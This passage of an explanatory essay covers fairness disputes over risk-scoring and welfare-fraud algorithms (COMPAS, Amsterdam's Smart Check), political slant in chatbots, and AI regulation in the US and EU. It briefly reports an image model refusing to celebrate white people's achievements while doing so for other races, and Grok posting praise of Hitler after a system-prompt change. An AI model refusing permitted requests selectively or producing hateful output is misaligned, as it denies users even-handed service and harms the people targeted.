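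But pretrial release has two purposes, protecting the public and not jailing people needlessly, which support different standards, so somebody has to weigh them. Chouldechova cites estimates that missing a reoffender is from 2.6 to more than 15 times as bad as a false alarm. By the reasoning that sets a chatbot's confidence threshold, a court that accepted 2.6 should flag anyone whose chance of reoffending is above 1/(1 + 2.6), or 28 per cent. At 15 the cut-off is 1/16, or about 6 per cent, and the court would flag nearly everyone, since police rearrested more than a fifth of even the low scorers. Railway companies have similar difficulty choosing a multiple for "gross disproportion".

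A law could settle what courts must do, but lawmakers would face an awkward choice. One way to equalise error rates is to use a different cut-off for each race, which Chouldechova thinks may be preferable in some cases. A Black defendant and a white defendant with the same score could then get different labels because of their race. The US Constitution makes it very hard for a government to justify that, and many people would call it plain discrimination.

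Northpointe's standard has the same problem with men and women. ProPublica found that 61.2 per cent of men with a high score reoffended within two years, compared with 47.5 per cent of women. A high score therefore overstated the risk that women would reoffend. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, but Broward County did not use it. The county would have had to treat men and women differently to make a score mean the same for both.

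People also disagree about which differences between defendants a risk score may fairly reflect. ProPublica found that defendants under 25 were 2.5 times as likely as middle-aged ones to get a medium or high score. It did not object to this, and it adjusted for age, sex, criminal record and later arrests when it estimated that Black defendants were 45 per cent more likely than white ones to get such a score. Nine years later, *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) tested a causal definition of fairness on the same data. Under this definition, race, sex and age may not directly affect the score, so adding points for youth is unfair. A defender of the points could answer that young people do commit more crime and that everyone is young at some point.

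### Arrests and offences

Barenstein (2019) showed in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* that ProPublica's data contained a clear error. ProPublica meant to follow everyone for two years, and its records ended on 1 April 2016, so it should have excluded anyone scored after 1 April 2014. It excluded those with no new arrest but kept 998 who had one. Removing them lowers the overall rate of new arrests from 45.1 to 36.2 per cent. It also lowers the share of flagged people who reoffended, from 63 to 55 per cent for Black defendants and from 59 to 49 per cent for white defendants. The false positive rates do not change, because they are calculated only from people with no new arrest.

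The correction slightly weakens Northpointe's case, because the gap in its preferred measure grows from four points to six. Northpointe had analysed the same files without noticing the mistake. Anyone can confirm Barenstein's correction by rerunning the calculation, whatever their view of fairness.

The difference between arrests and offences is much harder to deal with. Courts want to know who will commit another crime, but ProPublica counted new arrests, and Northpointe had done much the same in its own research. In the FBI figures that Chouldechova cites, American police solved 46 per cent of reported violent crimes and 19.4 per cent of reported property crimes, so some of the people both sides counted as not reoffending had probably just not been caught. Police also arrest people who have committed no crime.

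These errors could mean that the conflict between the two standards comes from policing. Suppose half of each group reoffends, but police arrest 80 per cent of the reoffenders in one group and 60 per cent in the other. The records will show base rates of 40 and 30 per cent, although the true rates are equal. Equal base rates are one of the two exceptions to the impossibility result, so in this example a score could satisfy both standards for actual offences.

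Arrest records do not necessarily exaggerate Black offending, however. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) cites ample evidence that members of racial minorities are more likely to be arrested for drug and traffic offences, which police find by looking for them. Its own results for violent crime were the opposite. In about 3.5 million incidents in 16 states, each with one victim and one offender, police arrested 56 per cent of white offenders and 42 per cent of Black offenders. The figures for robbery were 36 and 19 per cent, while the gaps for murder and rape were small.

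Much of the difference came from where the crimes took place. In Memphis, where 89 per cent of the offenders in reported simple assaults were Black, police made an arrest in 26 per cent of cases. In and around Nashville, where 57 per cent were Black, police made an arrest in 54 per cent of cases. Within each area, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may put less effort into crimes with Black victims, or that people who distrust the police are less willing to help them. The study covered only crimes that police knew about, and Florida was not among its 16 states, so it is unclear whether arrests in Broward County overstate or understate the difference between the groups.

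Railway investigators agree on whether a train derailed, even if they dispute the cause, and the number of derailments does not depend on which neighbourhoods inspectors patrol. With COMPAS, it is uncertain which predictions were wrong. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022), a study of how to trade fairness standards against each other, presents its COMPAS results only as a technical comparison with earlier work because the data contain no reliable record of who reoffended.

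### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Dutch officials had good reason to worry about bias. The national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits, and over six years the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in 2021. In Rotterdam, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, an algorithm ranked welfare recipients partly on their clothing and their fluency in Dutch.

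Amsterdam tried to do better with its own model, Smart Check, which it began designing in 2019. Caseworkers were sending some welfare applications to investigators, who could demand bank statements or visit people at home. More than half of those investigations found nothing wrong. The city wanted to use the model to investigate fewer people and choose them more accurately. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the main aim was to keep people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much has to pay it back.

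Amsterdam's welfare fraud model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as their assets and any earlier benefits, and learned from 3,400 past investigations. It did not use sex, nationality or age. The city chose a type of model whose workings staff could follow. It also gave the code and test results to journalists, whose findings appear in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), first published by *MIT Technology Review*, and in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

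The journalists' figures for the first version of the model show how much depends on the definition of fairness.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants | Worse for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the whole group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% | Non-Dutch |
| Share of the whole group flagged wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% | Non-Dutch |
| Of those not worth investigating, share flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% | Non-Dutch |
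| Of those flagged, share flagged wrongly | 39.6% | 33.3% | Dutch |

The model appears biased against Dutch applicants when judged by the share of its flags that were wrong, which is how Northpointe judged COMPAS. The other three measures show the opposite bias. Amsterdam chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged. Officials reasoned that needless investigations harm people and that the groups should bear this harm equally.

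That is a sensible reason, but a model can satisfy this measure while wrongly flagging a larger share of the honest applicants in one group than in another. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 applicants and the model wrongly flags 80 people in each. By Amsterdam's definition, it treats the groups equally. But if 500 people in one group and 800 in the other filled in their applications correctly, an honest applicant has a 16 per cent chance of a needless investigation in the first group and a 10 per cent chance in the second. ProPublica would presumably have called that difference biased.

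### The Participation Council objects

In autumn 2021 the city presented its plan to the Participation Council, a 15-member advisory committee of benefit recipients and their advocates. The council persuaded the city to use fewer facts about each applicant and to leave out age, but it still opposed the project after two more meetings. In March 2022 it wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that the city should stop it. It argued that screening every applicant with an algorithm was "disproportionate" because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent.

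Open Research Amsterdam, a platform for the city's research, says the council gave "valuable input" on the design and use of the algorithm. This is true but leaves out the council's main advice. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the council would ever have agreed, because he thought its members were too emotional about the benefits system and feared another scandal. They may well have been emotional, but they were also the people whose bank statements the investigators would read, and their objection applied even if the model was accurate.

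Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had a similar objection. He thought the city was pursuing a fundamentally bad idea, even though it had done everything that experts on responsible AI recommend. He asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to benefits but had not applied.

### Correcting the bias, and the pilot

The city went ahead, and in May 2022 its analysts tested the first version of the model on recent applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was about 30 per cent more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The analysts ran the same test on the human caseworkers, which few organisations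 do, and found that the caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

The team then changed how much each past case counted in training. Among the cases that staff had labelled worth investigating, it gave less weight to people with non-Western nationalities and more to people with Western ones. Among the other cases it did the reverse. The gap between nationalities almost vanished on the city's chosen measure. But Lighthouse Reports found that the gap in how often a flag was wrong had grown substantially, as would be expected mathematically. The first version had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people. They fared even worse under the new version, and the city had not checked for this.

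For a few months in mid-2023, Amsterdam used the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications. It flagged more people than caseworkers had and was hardly better at picking out the applications that deserved attention. The bias had also reversed, with the model now wrongly flagging Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22 per cent more often than men.

De Koning could not say for certain that the model did not discriminate, but he and others wanted about another year to improve it. Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023. He later told the city council that he would have found it very hard to justify a pilot whose algorithm "contained enormous bias". The city put the cost at roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

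### What a safety case could have settled

Amsterdam published an argument for Smart Check that resembles the top-level claims of a safety case. Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Dutch government's public list of algorithms, claims that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, is better than staff at selecting applications to investigate, and leads to fewer needless investigations. The pilot's results contradicted the second and third claims and cast serious doubt on the first. The entry now lists the model as out of use but still describes these advantages.

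A full safety case might have exposed some of the weaknesses before the city tried the model on real applicants. More than half of the cases in the training data were worth investigating, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of the people they dealt with. A reviewer would have found this quickly by checking whether the training data matched the conditions of use, as engineers would for a camera on a train. Lighthouse Reports thinks the mismatch helps explain why the model flagged too many people, and that a higher cut-off could easily have fixed that problem, but the reversal of the bias is harder to explain.

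In a safety case, the city would also have had to state how much evidence was enough. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 82 of the men and 100 of the women, or 22 per cent more women. Even with an unbiased model, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in six. To have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing such a gap from chance, the city would have needed about 3,100 people of each sex. So a pilot of 1,600 applications may have been too small to show whether the model was biased against women, and an apparently fair result would also have been weak evidence. The city could have worked this out in advance and stated what result would make it stop.

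Even a large pilot would have measured the model's bias by comparing its results with staff judgements. The city acknowledged that staff had to use their own judgement in labelling an application as worth investigating. If they were more suspicious of some groups, a model that matched their labels perfectly would look accurate and unbiased. A safety case could have required two employees to label each application independently, which would have shown how often they disagreed but would not have revealed a prejudice they shared.

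The city also could not have learned from more testing which groups to compare. De Zwart warned that a model could be fair to migrants overall and still unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postcodes. Five yes-or-no characteristics make 32 combinations, and 1,600 applications spread evenly over them would leave only 50 in each. The city could not test every combination, so it had to decide whose unfair treatment mattered most. It chose to compare applicants by nationality but not by whether they were parents.

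A safety case also cannot settle which of the four measures in the table to use. Engineers can show that a model meets a stated definition of fairness within a stated margin, but the same model passes or fails depending on which definition the city adopts as its failure criterion. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, thought that questions such as what bias is belonged to politics or ethics and could not go "into a checkbox". The project had been under way for years before council members learned of it, in the month when officials planned to start the pilot, and nobody asked them to vote on it.

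The Participation Council had objected even earlier. The council and the city, in its register entry, both referred to proportionality but meant different things by it. The city considered the model proportionate if it caused fewer needless investigations than caseworkers did. The council thought it disproportionate to put every applicant through such a system when so few were committing fraud. Evidence could have proved the city's claim without changing the council's view, just as a perfect safety case for a reactor does not oblige anyone to want nuclear power. A right of appeal would probably not have changed many minds either. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* reports a study of benefit recipients' views in which a hypothetical right of appeal increased trust in AI only slightly and did not overcome their basic opposition to it.

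Groot Wassink's decision left the caseworkers in charge, although the city's own test had found them biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, pointed out that going back to them was also a decision. He has a good point if the question is which process wrongs fewer people, and it is also a reason to compare a train's camera with a human driver. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council said her group had always considered the caseworkers' process discriminatory. Amsterdam promised a report on the caseworkers' biases but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

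## Political slant and offensive output in chatbots

Everyone in the Amsterdam dispute agreed that a needless investigation was bad for the applicant. People who complain about a chatbot's politics often lack such common ground, because one group may object to the correction that another demands.

In February 2024, some users who asked Google's Gemini chatbot for a picture of a German soldier in 1943 got Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms. Others got popes and American Founding Fathers of the wrong race or sex. Google suspended Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people on 22 February. Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice-president, said engineers had tuned the model to show a range of people but had not accounted for requests where a range was plainly wrong.

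The tuning was meant to correct an earlier fault. In 2023 Bloomberg generated thousands of images with another model, Stable Diffusion, and found that women made up about 3 per cent of its "judges", compared with 34 per cent of real American judges. Hardly anyone defended the soldiers as historically accurate, so there was broad agreement that those images were a failure. It is harder to say how many women should appear when a user asks only for "a judge". Someone who wants pictures to match today's courts would choose 34 per cent and see half as a distortion, while someone who thinks pictures influence which careers girls consider might choose half and see 34 per cent as repeating old discrimination.

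### The order on "woke AI"

*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order President Trump issued on 23 July 2025, cites the Gemini images without naming Google. It also cites a model that refused to produce images celebrating the achievements of white people but produced them for other races. The order lets federal agencies buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" forbids developers from deliberately building in partisan or ideological judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

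The neutrality rule would apply equally to a developer who secretly favoured either party. Trump's reasons for it are less balanced. He described diversity, equity and inclusion as a "destructive" ideology, and listed "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts it brings into AI. A historian who thinks systemic racism shaped American housing would consider a model slanted if it avoided the idea. Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* contrasts the order with one by President Biden, which warned that AI had intensified inequality and caused new kinds of discrimination. Both presidents claimed to oppose discrimination, but Trump considers part of Biden's remedy discriminatory.

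The order requires agencies to write its principles into new contracts, and a supplier that fails to correct a violation can lose the contract and have to pay for removing its model. The president's budget office, OMB, set out the details in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (December 2025). Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules and give staff a way to report answers that violate the principles. The guidance does not apply to national security systems, and it expires after two years unless OMB extends it. It contains no test for whether an answer is biased, so two employees could report the same answer for opposite reasons.

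### Colorado's law and the charge of false results

On the day the budget office issued its guidance, Trump signed a second order, directed at the states. In the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he claimed that a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination" might "even force AI models to produce false results". The law, passed in 2024, required the developers and users of certain AI systems to take reasonable care to avoid discrimination in decisions such as who gets a job, a loan or a home.

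Trump wrote that models might give false results to avoid a "differential treatment or impact" on protected groups, but he left out the word "unlawful", which comes before that phrase in the law's definition. Still, the law might have tempted some companies to falsify results. Suppose software tells landlords how likely each applicant is to miss the rent, and its estimates are higher on average for one ethnic group. A developer who feared liability could falsify that group's estimates by lowering them below what the evidence supports. The developer could instead stop using a factor that separates the groups without predicting much, or a landlord could keep the estimates and accept slightly riskier tenants. Neither change would make the software report anything untrue. The law did not expressly require companies to embed ideological bias, as Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias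 Lacks Conviction* points out.

The law's opponents had a stronger argument about one of its exemptions. In April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block the law. According to PPC Land's *xAI sues Colorado to block AI bias law claiming First Amendment violations*, the company objected that the law's definition of discrimination excluded using a system to widen a pool of applicants "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". xAI called this viewpoint discrimination. The Justice Department supported the challenge, arguing that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reported that the department had never before intervened in a case against a state's AI rules. The exemption does favor one view of which unequal effects are acceptable, though a supporter can answer that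 widening a pool takes nothing from anyone already in it.

On 14 May 2026, before Colorado's AI law took effect, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that drops the duty of care against algorithmic discrimination, according to Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026). The new duties are mostly procedural. A company must tell people when software materially influences an important decision about them, such as one on a job, a loan or medical care. If the decision goes against them, the company must explain the software's role within 30 days. They can then ask to correct false personal data and to have a person reconsider the decision. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) records votes of 34 to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House, within two weeks of the bill's introduction.

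An inspector can check whether a company sent a notice on time without deciding what a fair outcome is, which may partly explain why so few legislators objected. But the new law does little to address the original complaint. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, notes that people can correct factual errors but not opinions, predictions or scores. A rejected tenant could therefore correct a wrong salary, but not a score she considers biased. She could still sue under older discrimination laws, and the new law sets out how courts should divide fault between the developer and the company using the software.

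The duties begin on 1 January 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine cautioned in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) that xAI's lawsuit could delay them. Enforcement may start later, because LawFuel reported in June that a court stay on enforcement also covered the replacement statute. The stay lasts until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction, and xAI need not file that request until the state has finished its detailed rules, which were still in draft in October. The state's attorney general has promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw (2026) objected for the US Chamber of Commerce, in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, that such a promise is not binding.

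### Ten raters and one joke

Colorado could fall back on procedural rules, but a company that trains a chatbot has to decide which answers are acceptable. Companies usually pay people to rate answers and then combine the ratings into one label.

Suppose ten raters, five believers and five nonbelievers, judge a chatbot's joke about a religion. Half of them find it offensive, which could happen in very different ways.

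| | Split between the groups | Split inside both groups |
|---|---|---|
| Believers who object | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Non-believers who object | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Majority vote | Tie | Tie |
| Average (0 = acceptable, 1 = offensive) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If five believers find a joke offensive and five non-believers do not, a majority vote needs an eleventh rater to break the tie. The label then depends on which group that rater comes from, and the record contains only "offensive" or "acceptable". Averaging the ten ratings gives 0.5, which looks like mild doubt even though no rater was unsure. The average also changes with the makeup of the panel. The same joke would score 0.8 with eight believers and two non-believers, and 0.2 with two believers and eight non-believers.

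The difference between the two columns is unlikely to be due to chance. Five objections can be distributed among ten people in 252 ways. The groups split three to two in 200 of these, and all five objections come from one group in only 2. If belief had nothing to do with the ratings, a split this complete would occur less than 1 per cent of the time.

A company could keep the groups separate and block any joke that most members of either group find offensive. That would protect the believers, but it would give every group a veto, and with enough groups the chatbot could hardly joke about anything. The company would also have to choose which groups count, as Amsterdam did.

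In 2023, Lora Aroyo and colleagues at Google built a dataset called DICES to preserve such disagreements. Raters from different backgrounds judged conversations in which people had deliberately provoked a chatbot into unsafe replies. In one part, 123 Americans each rated the same 350 conversations. In the other, raters in the United States and India judged 990 conversations, with about 60 to 70 ratings for each. The dataset keeps every rating, along with the rater's sex, age and ethnic group.

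Christopher Homan and colleagues analysed both parts and found that combinations of these characteristics mattered, such as sex and ethnicity, which together had strong effects, particularly among South Asian and East Asian women. An analysis of sex or ethnicity alone could miss this. But even DICES is too small to reveal much about a single conversation. If the 123 Americans fall into five ethnic groups of about 25, two groups must differ by roughly 28 percentage points on one conversation before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

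Engineers often treat disagreement among raters as noise. Sometimes they are right, because raters misread conversations and get tired, just as a train inspector can mistakenly record a derailment that never happened. But a believer who finds the joke offensive is not making a mistake, so collecting more ratings would measure the division among raters more precisely without removing it.

### Measuring political slant

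One large study found more agreement about political slant in chatbots than the public debate suggests. In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies. They then showed pairs of answers to 10,007 Americans and collected 180,126 judgements, about 18 from each person.

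On 18 of the 30 questions, respondents thought nearly all the models leaned left. Republicans saw a stronger slant, but Democrats also saw one in the models of seven of the eight companies. Respondents rated OpenAI's models the most slanted, followed by xAI's. The slant they saw in OpenAI's models was about four times what they saw in Google's. When the researchers told models to answer neutrally, the answers expressed more ambivalence and respondents found them less slanted.

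Democrats noticed the slant too, so it is hard to dismiss as Republican grievance. But the study measured how answers seemed to readers, not whether they were fair or true. If the evidence on a question favours one party, an accurate answer may look slanted, and hedging where the facts are clear could improve a model's rating.

OpenAI tried to define bias by particular faults in an answer. In October 2025 it published a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics, with the questions on each topic ranging from emotionally charged liberal wording to emotionally charged conservative wording. Another model scored the answers from 0 to 1 on five faults:

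- dismissing the user's view;
- inflaming it;
- presenting political opinions as the model's own;
- covering only one side;
- refusing to answer without good reason.

The GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower for bias than their predecessors. Charged liberal questions drew more biased answers than charged conservative ones. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT's real answers showed any sign of political bias, though most conversations are not about politics. Users were sending about 2.5 billion messages a day in July 2025, so a rate of 0.01 per cent would mean about 250,000 biased answers daily.

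Anthropic's November 2025 test used 1,350 pairs of opposing requests, such as one to defend a policy and one to attack it, across 150 topics. A Claude model judged whether the two answers were equally thorough and willing. It rated Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro even-handed 97 per cent of the time, xAI's Grok 4 96 per cent, two Claude models 95 and 94 per cent, OpenAI's GPT-5 89 per cent and Meta's Llama 4 66 per cent. If each pair counts as a pass or a fail, chance could easily explain the one-point gap between the Claude models, but not their lead over Llama.

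Anthropic's own model did the grading, which is awkward, although two rivals' models scored higher than Claude. When Anthropic used GPT-5 as the grader, the two graders agreed on 92 per cent of cases. A similar check with human graders produced 85 per cent agreement. The higher figure shows that the models are consistent, but two models with the same slant would also agree with each other.

Google's models did best in both the Westwood study and Anthropic's test, but xAI's were among the most slanted in the first and nearly the most even-handed in the second. The studies used different versions of Grok, which may explain some of this. They also measured different things. A model can write equally good essays for both parties and still lean one way when answering a plain question. The companies have since released newer models, so the methods are now more useful than the rankings.

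### Four kinds of neutrality

Each test relies on a definition of a neutral answer, and reasonable definitions can require different answers when, for example, a tenant asks a chatbot, "Should our city cap rents?"

| Definition of neutrality | What the chatbot would do | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Treat mirrored requests equally | Write equally good essays for and against a cap | The tenant did not ask for an essay, and the definition does not settle how to answer her |
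| Match expert opinion | Lean against a cap | Economists have no special authority on whether to put existing tenants before newcomers |
| Match public opinion | Probably lean towards a cap, which polls often favour | Californians voted down measures to allow wider rent control in 2018, 2020 and 2024 |
| Decline to answer | Send her elsewhere | She loses evidence that either side might use |

The expert answer is well supported within its limits. In 2012 a University of Chicago panel of economists considered whether rent limits had improved the amount and quality of affordable housing in cities such as New York. Two per cent agreed that they had, and 81 per cent disagreed. A chatbot that left this out to sound balanced would arguably fail the first principle in Trump's order, truth-seeking, while one that went on to tell the tenant how to vote would arguably fail the second, neutrality. The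 best answer probably reports the economists' view and then explains what they cannot decide for her, but this also requires judging which parts of the question the facts can settle.

Equal treatment also requires deciding first which questions have two legitimate sides. Few people want a chatbot to argue for Holocaust denial as persuasively as it argues against it, but most would accept equally persuasive essays for and against rent control. Other questions fall between these cases, and people disagree about whether they have two legitimate sides.

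Jillian Fisher and colleagues argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) that no model can be fully neutral. Developers choose the training data and the people who rate the answers, and every choice favours some views. Whether an answer seems neutral also depends on the reader. A chatbot that took tax-funded healthcare for granted would hardly seem political in Britain, but it would in the United States.

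Fisher and colleagues borrow the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and describe eight ways to approximate it still. A model might refuse to answer, present several reasonable views, or be open about its leaning. A country might also have many models with different leanings, as it does with newspapers. Researchers can test whether a model does these things, and the gap between 66 and 97 per cent in Anthropic's results suggests that developers have a good deal of control.

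Safety regulators are used to imperfect systems, and passengers agree that fewer collisions are better. Voters disagree about where the political centre is, so a change that brings a chatbot closer to one voter's idea of it may move it away from another's. Developers can partly avoid this problem by comparing responses to mirrored requests, such as requests for speeches supporting each party's tax plan. If the chatbot writes a full speech for one plan and three grudging sentences for the other, a developer can close the gap without first deciding which plan is moderate.

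### What a regulator could inspect

A regulator could begin with the *system prompt*, the instructions that a company gives its chatbot before the user types anything. The case of Grok shows that publishing this prompt is useful but has limits. In July 2025 Grok praised Hitler in posts on the social network X, a failure that few people disputed. xAI had been publishing Grok's system prompts since an earlier incident that May, so outsiders could see that it had recently told Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated, and that it then deleted the line. But when xAI explained the episode a few days later, it blamed other instructions, in outdated code. A published prompt is good evidence only if the chatbot is actually using it, and it does not show any slant that the model acquired in training.

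Trump's July order lets suppliers meet the neutrality rule partly by disclosing system prompts, but OMB does not require agencies to ask for them. Agencies must request an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or its data, user guides and a way to send complaints. They may also request the system prompt, the results of tests with paired political questions, and any changes the developer made to satisfy another government. An agency checking for slant would probably start with these optional items. Hickok (2026) criticised OMB's guidance for letting suppliers evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

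In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, proposed a policy on AI accuracy. Under the draft, a company may be deceiving customers if it steers a model towards "undisclosed ideological objectives". Ordinary hallucinations would not count as deception, according to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), though misleading claims about how often they happen might. In principle, the FTC could compare a company's promises with its conduct and let the company choose its model's politics.

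Someone at the FTC would have to decide which objectives are ideological. Arnold & Porter expects companies to object that the draft does not clearly define "accuracy" or "objectivity", and quotes the draft's example of a developer who secretly distorts answers to correct "historical injustices". The same rule should also cover a developer who secretly trains a model to play those injustices down. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, object that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth. ZwillGen's *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026) adds that the draft misunderstands how developers build AI systems. Developers do have to choose what a model should do when accuracy, safety and helpfulness conflict, so "steering" is a normal part of building a model.

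The draft also singles out Colorado, and the FTC argues that federal law can override a state law that pushes companies into deceiving their customers. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* suggests that a company could obey both federal and state law by stating prominently and repeatedly that it designed its system to put, for example, compliance with state law ahead of customers' expectations of accuracy. But that disclosure could mislead customers. A landlord's software might comply with Colorado's law by ignoring a useless factor and become no less accurate, yet the company would be advertising it as a compromise.

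Consistency tests would leave less to the regulator's opinion. Each party could submit requests, and the regulator's staff could rewrite each one with the political sides swapped. A program could then count how often a chatbot refused each side's requests and how much it wrote for each. People would still have to judge the quality of the answers, but the regulator could recruit equal numbers of judges from each party and publish the two groups' scores separately, so that readers could see a 5 to 5 split.

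The regulator would need new requests for each version of a model, since a developer could train the model to do well on known requests. It would also need a list of topics that should be tested with mirror-image requests. The two parties could probably agree to include tax plans, but they disagree about whether systemic racism belongs on the list.

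## The EU AI Act: product-safety law applied to fundamental rights

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, already treats injuries and discrimination under one procedure. It extends the rules for lifts, toys and medical devices to software that sorts job applications, scores borrowers or checks welfare claims. A company that sells such software must control the risk to people's fundamental rights in much the same way as a lift maker controls the risk of crushing a passenger. But people often disagree about whether a hiring program has discriminated, while they rarely disagree about whether a lift has crushed someone.

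### Two routes to "high-risk"

Most of the Act's duties apply to *high-risk* systems. An AI system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that European law already regulates, such as a lift or a medical device, or because of what people use it for. An annex lists eight areas of use: biometrics (such as recognising faces), critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and welfare, policing, migration, and courts and elections. COMPAS and Amsterdam's Smart Check would probably both count as high-risk if introduced in Europe now.

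The two routes roughly separate agreed harms from contested ones. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, limits "safety component" to parts that protect people's health and safety or their property, or whose failure would endanger them. AI that only makes a product more convenient does not count. The listed uses mostly involve decisions that can wrong people without injuring them. Trains, cars and aircraft stay largely under their own safety laws, which will incorporate the Act's requirements over time.

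### Article 9 and the missing threshold

Article 9 tells the company that makes a high-risk system, its *provider*, to manage risk throughout the system's life:

1. Identify known and foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system as intended.
2. Estimate those risks, including the risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee.
3. Add any risks that come to light after the system is on sale.
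4. Remove or reduce risks through design where possible, control the rest, and give users information and training.

The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable". The provider must also test the system against metrics and probability thresholds it has set in advance.

A railway engineer would recognise all of this, but the Act does not say how much risk is acceptable. A British railway company can at least apply the test of gross disproportion. The provider of a hiring program has to decide for itself which error rate to compare between men and women, and how large a difference to allow. The choice of error rate determined whether COMPAS passed or failed.

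Different rights are also hard to add together. British railways count ten major injuries as one death, but there is no accepted conversion rate between privacy and equal treatment. The method that the European Commission issued for EU-funded AI researchers, described in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026), does not need one. Researchers rate likelihood and severity on four levels for each right, without numerical scores or averaging across rights, so excellent privacy cannot cancel out a serious risk of discrimination. However, the method cannot rank two designs if one is better for privacy and the other for equality.

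Testing whether a system treats ethnic groups differently requires data on people's ethnicity, which European privacy law restricts. The July amendments let providers and users of AI process such sensitive data if they strictly need it to detect and correct bias, but they must delete it afterwards.

### Who checks the provider

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must show that it meets the Act's requirements through a *conformity assessment*. The provider then signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark, which also appears on toys and kettles. For many medical devices, an independent organisation called a *notified body* examines the evidence. Among the high-risk uses the Act lists, only biometric systems can need a notified body, so providers of hiring, credit and welfare software assess their own systems.

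The contested harms therefore get less outside scrutiny than the agreed ones. This is partly defensible, because an engineer who can tell whether a door sensor works has no special authority to say whether a gap between two groups is fair. But an outsider could check the provider's arithmetic without judging fairness, as Barenstein did with the COMPAS data.

Public bodies must make their own assessment of a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. So must banks and insurers that use AI for credit scores or for pricing life and health insurance. Rijo gives 2 December 2027 as the date when these assessments begin.

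### The timetable after the amendments

The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026. The amendments postponed them, mainly because the technical standards were late and many countries had not set up the authorities to enforce the rules.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses of AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for makers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, and enforcement of the rules then in force |
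| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the listed uses (16 months late) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products (12 months late) |

The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo still thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), she calls the changes to the Act "more cosmetic than real" because they mostly delay its requirements.

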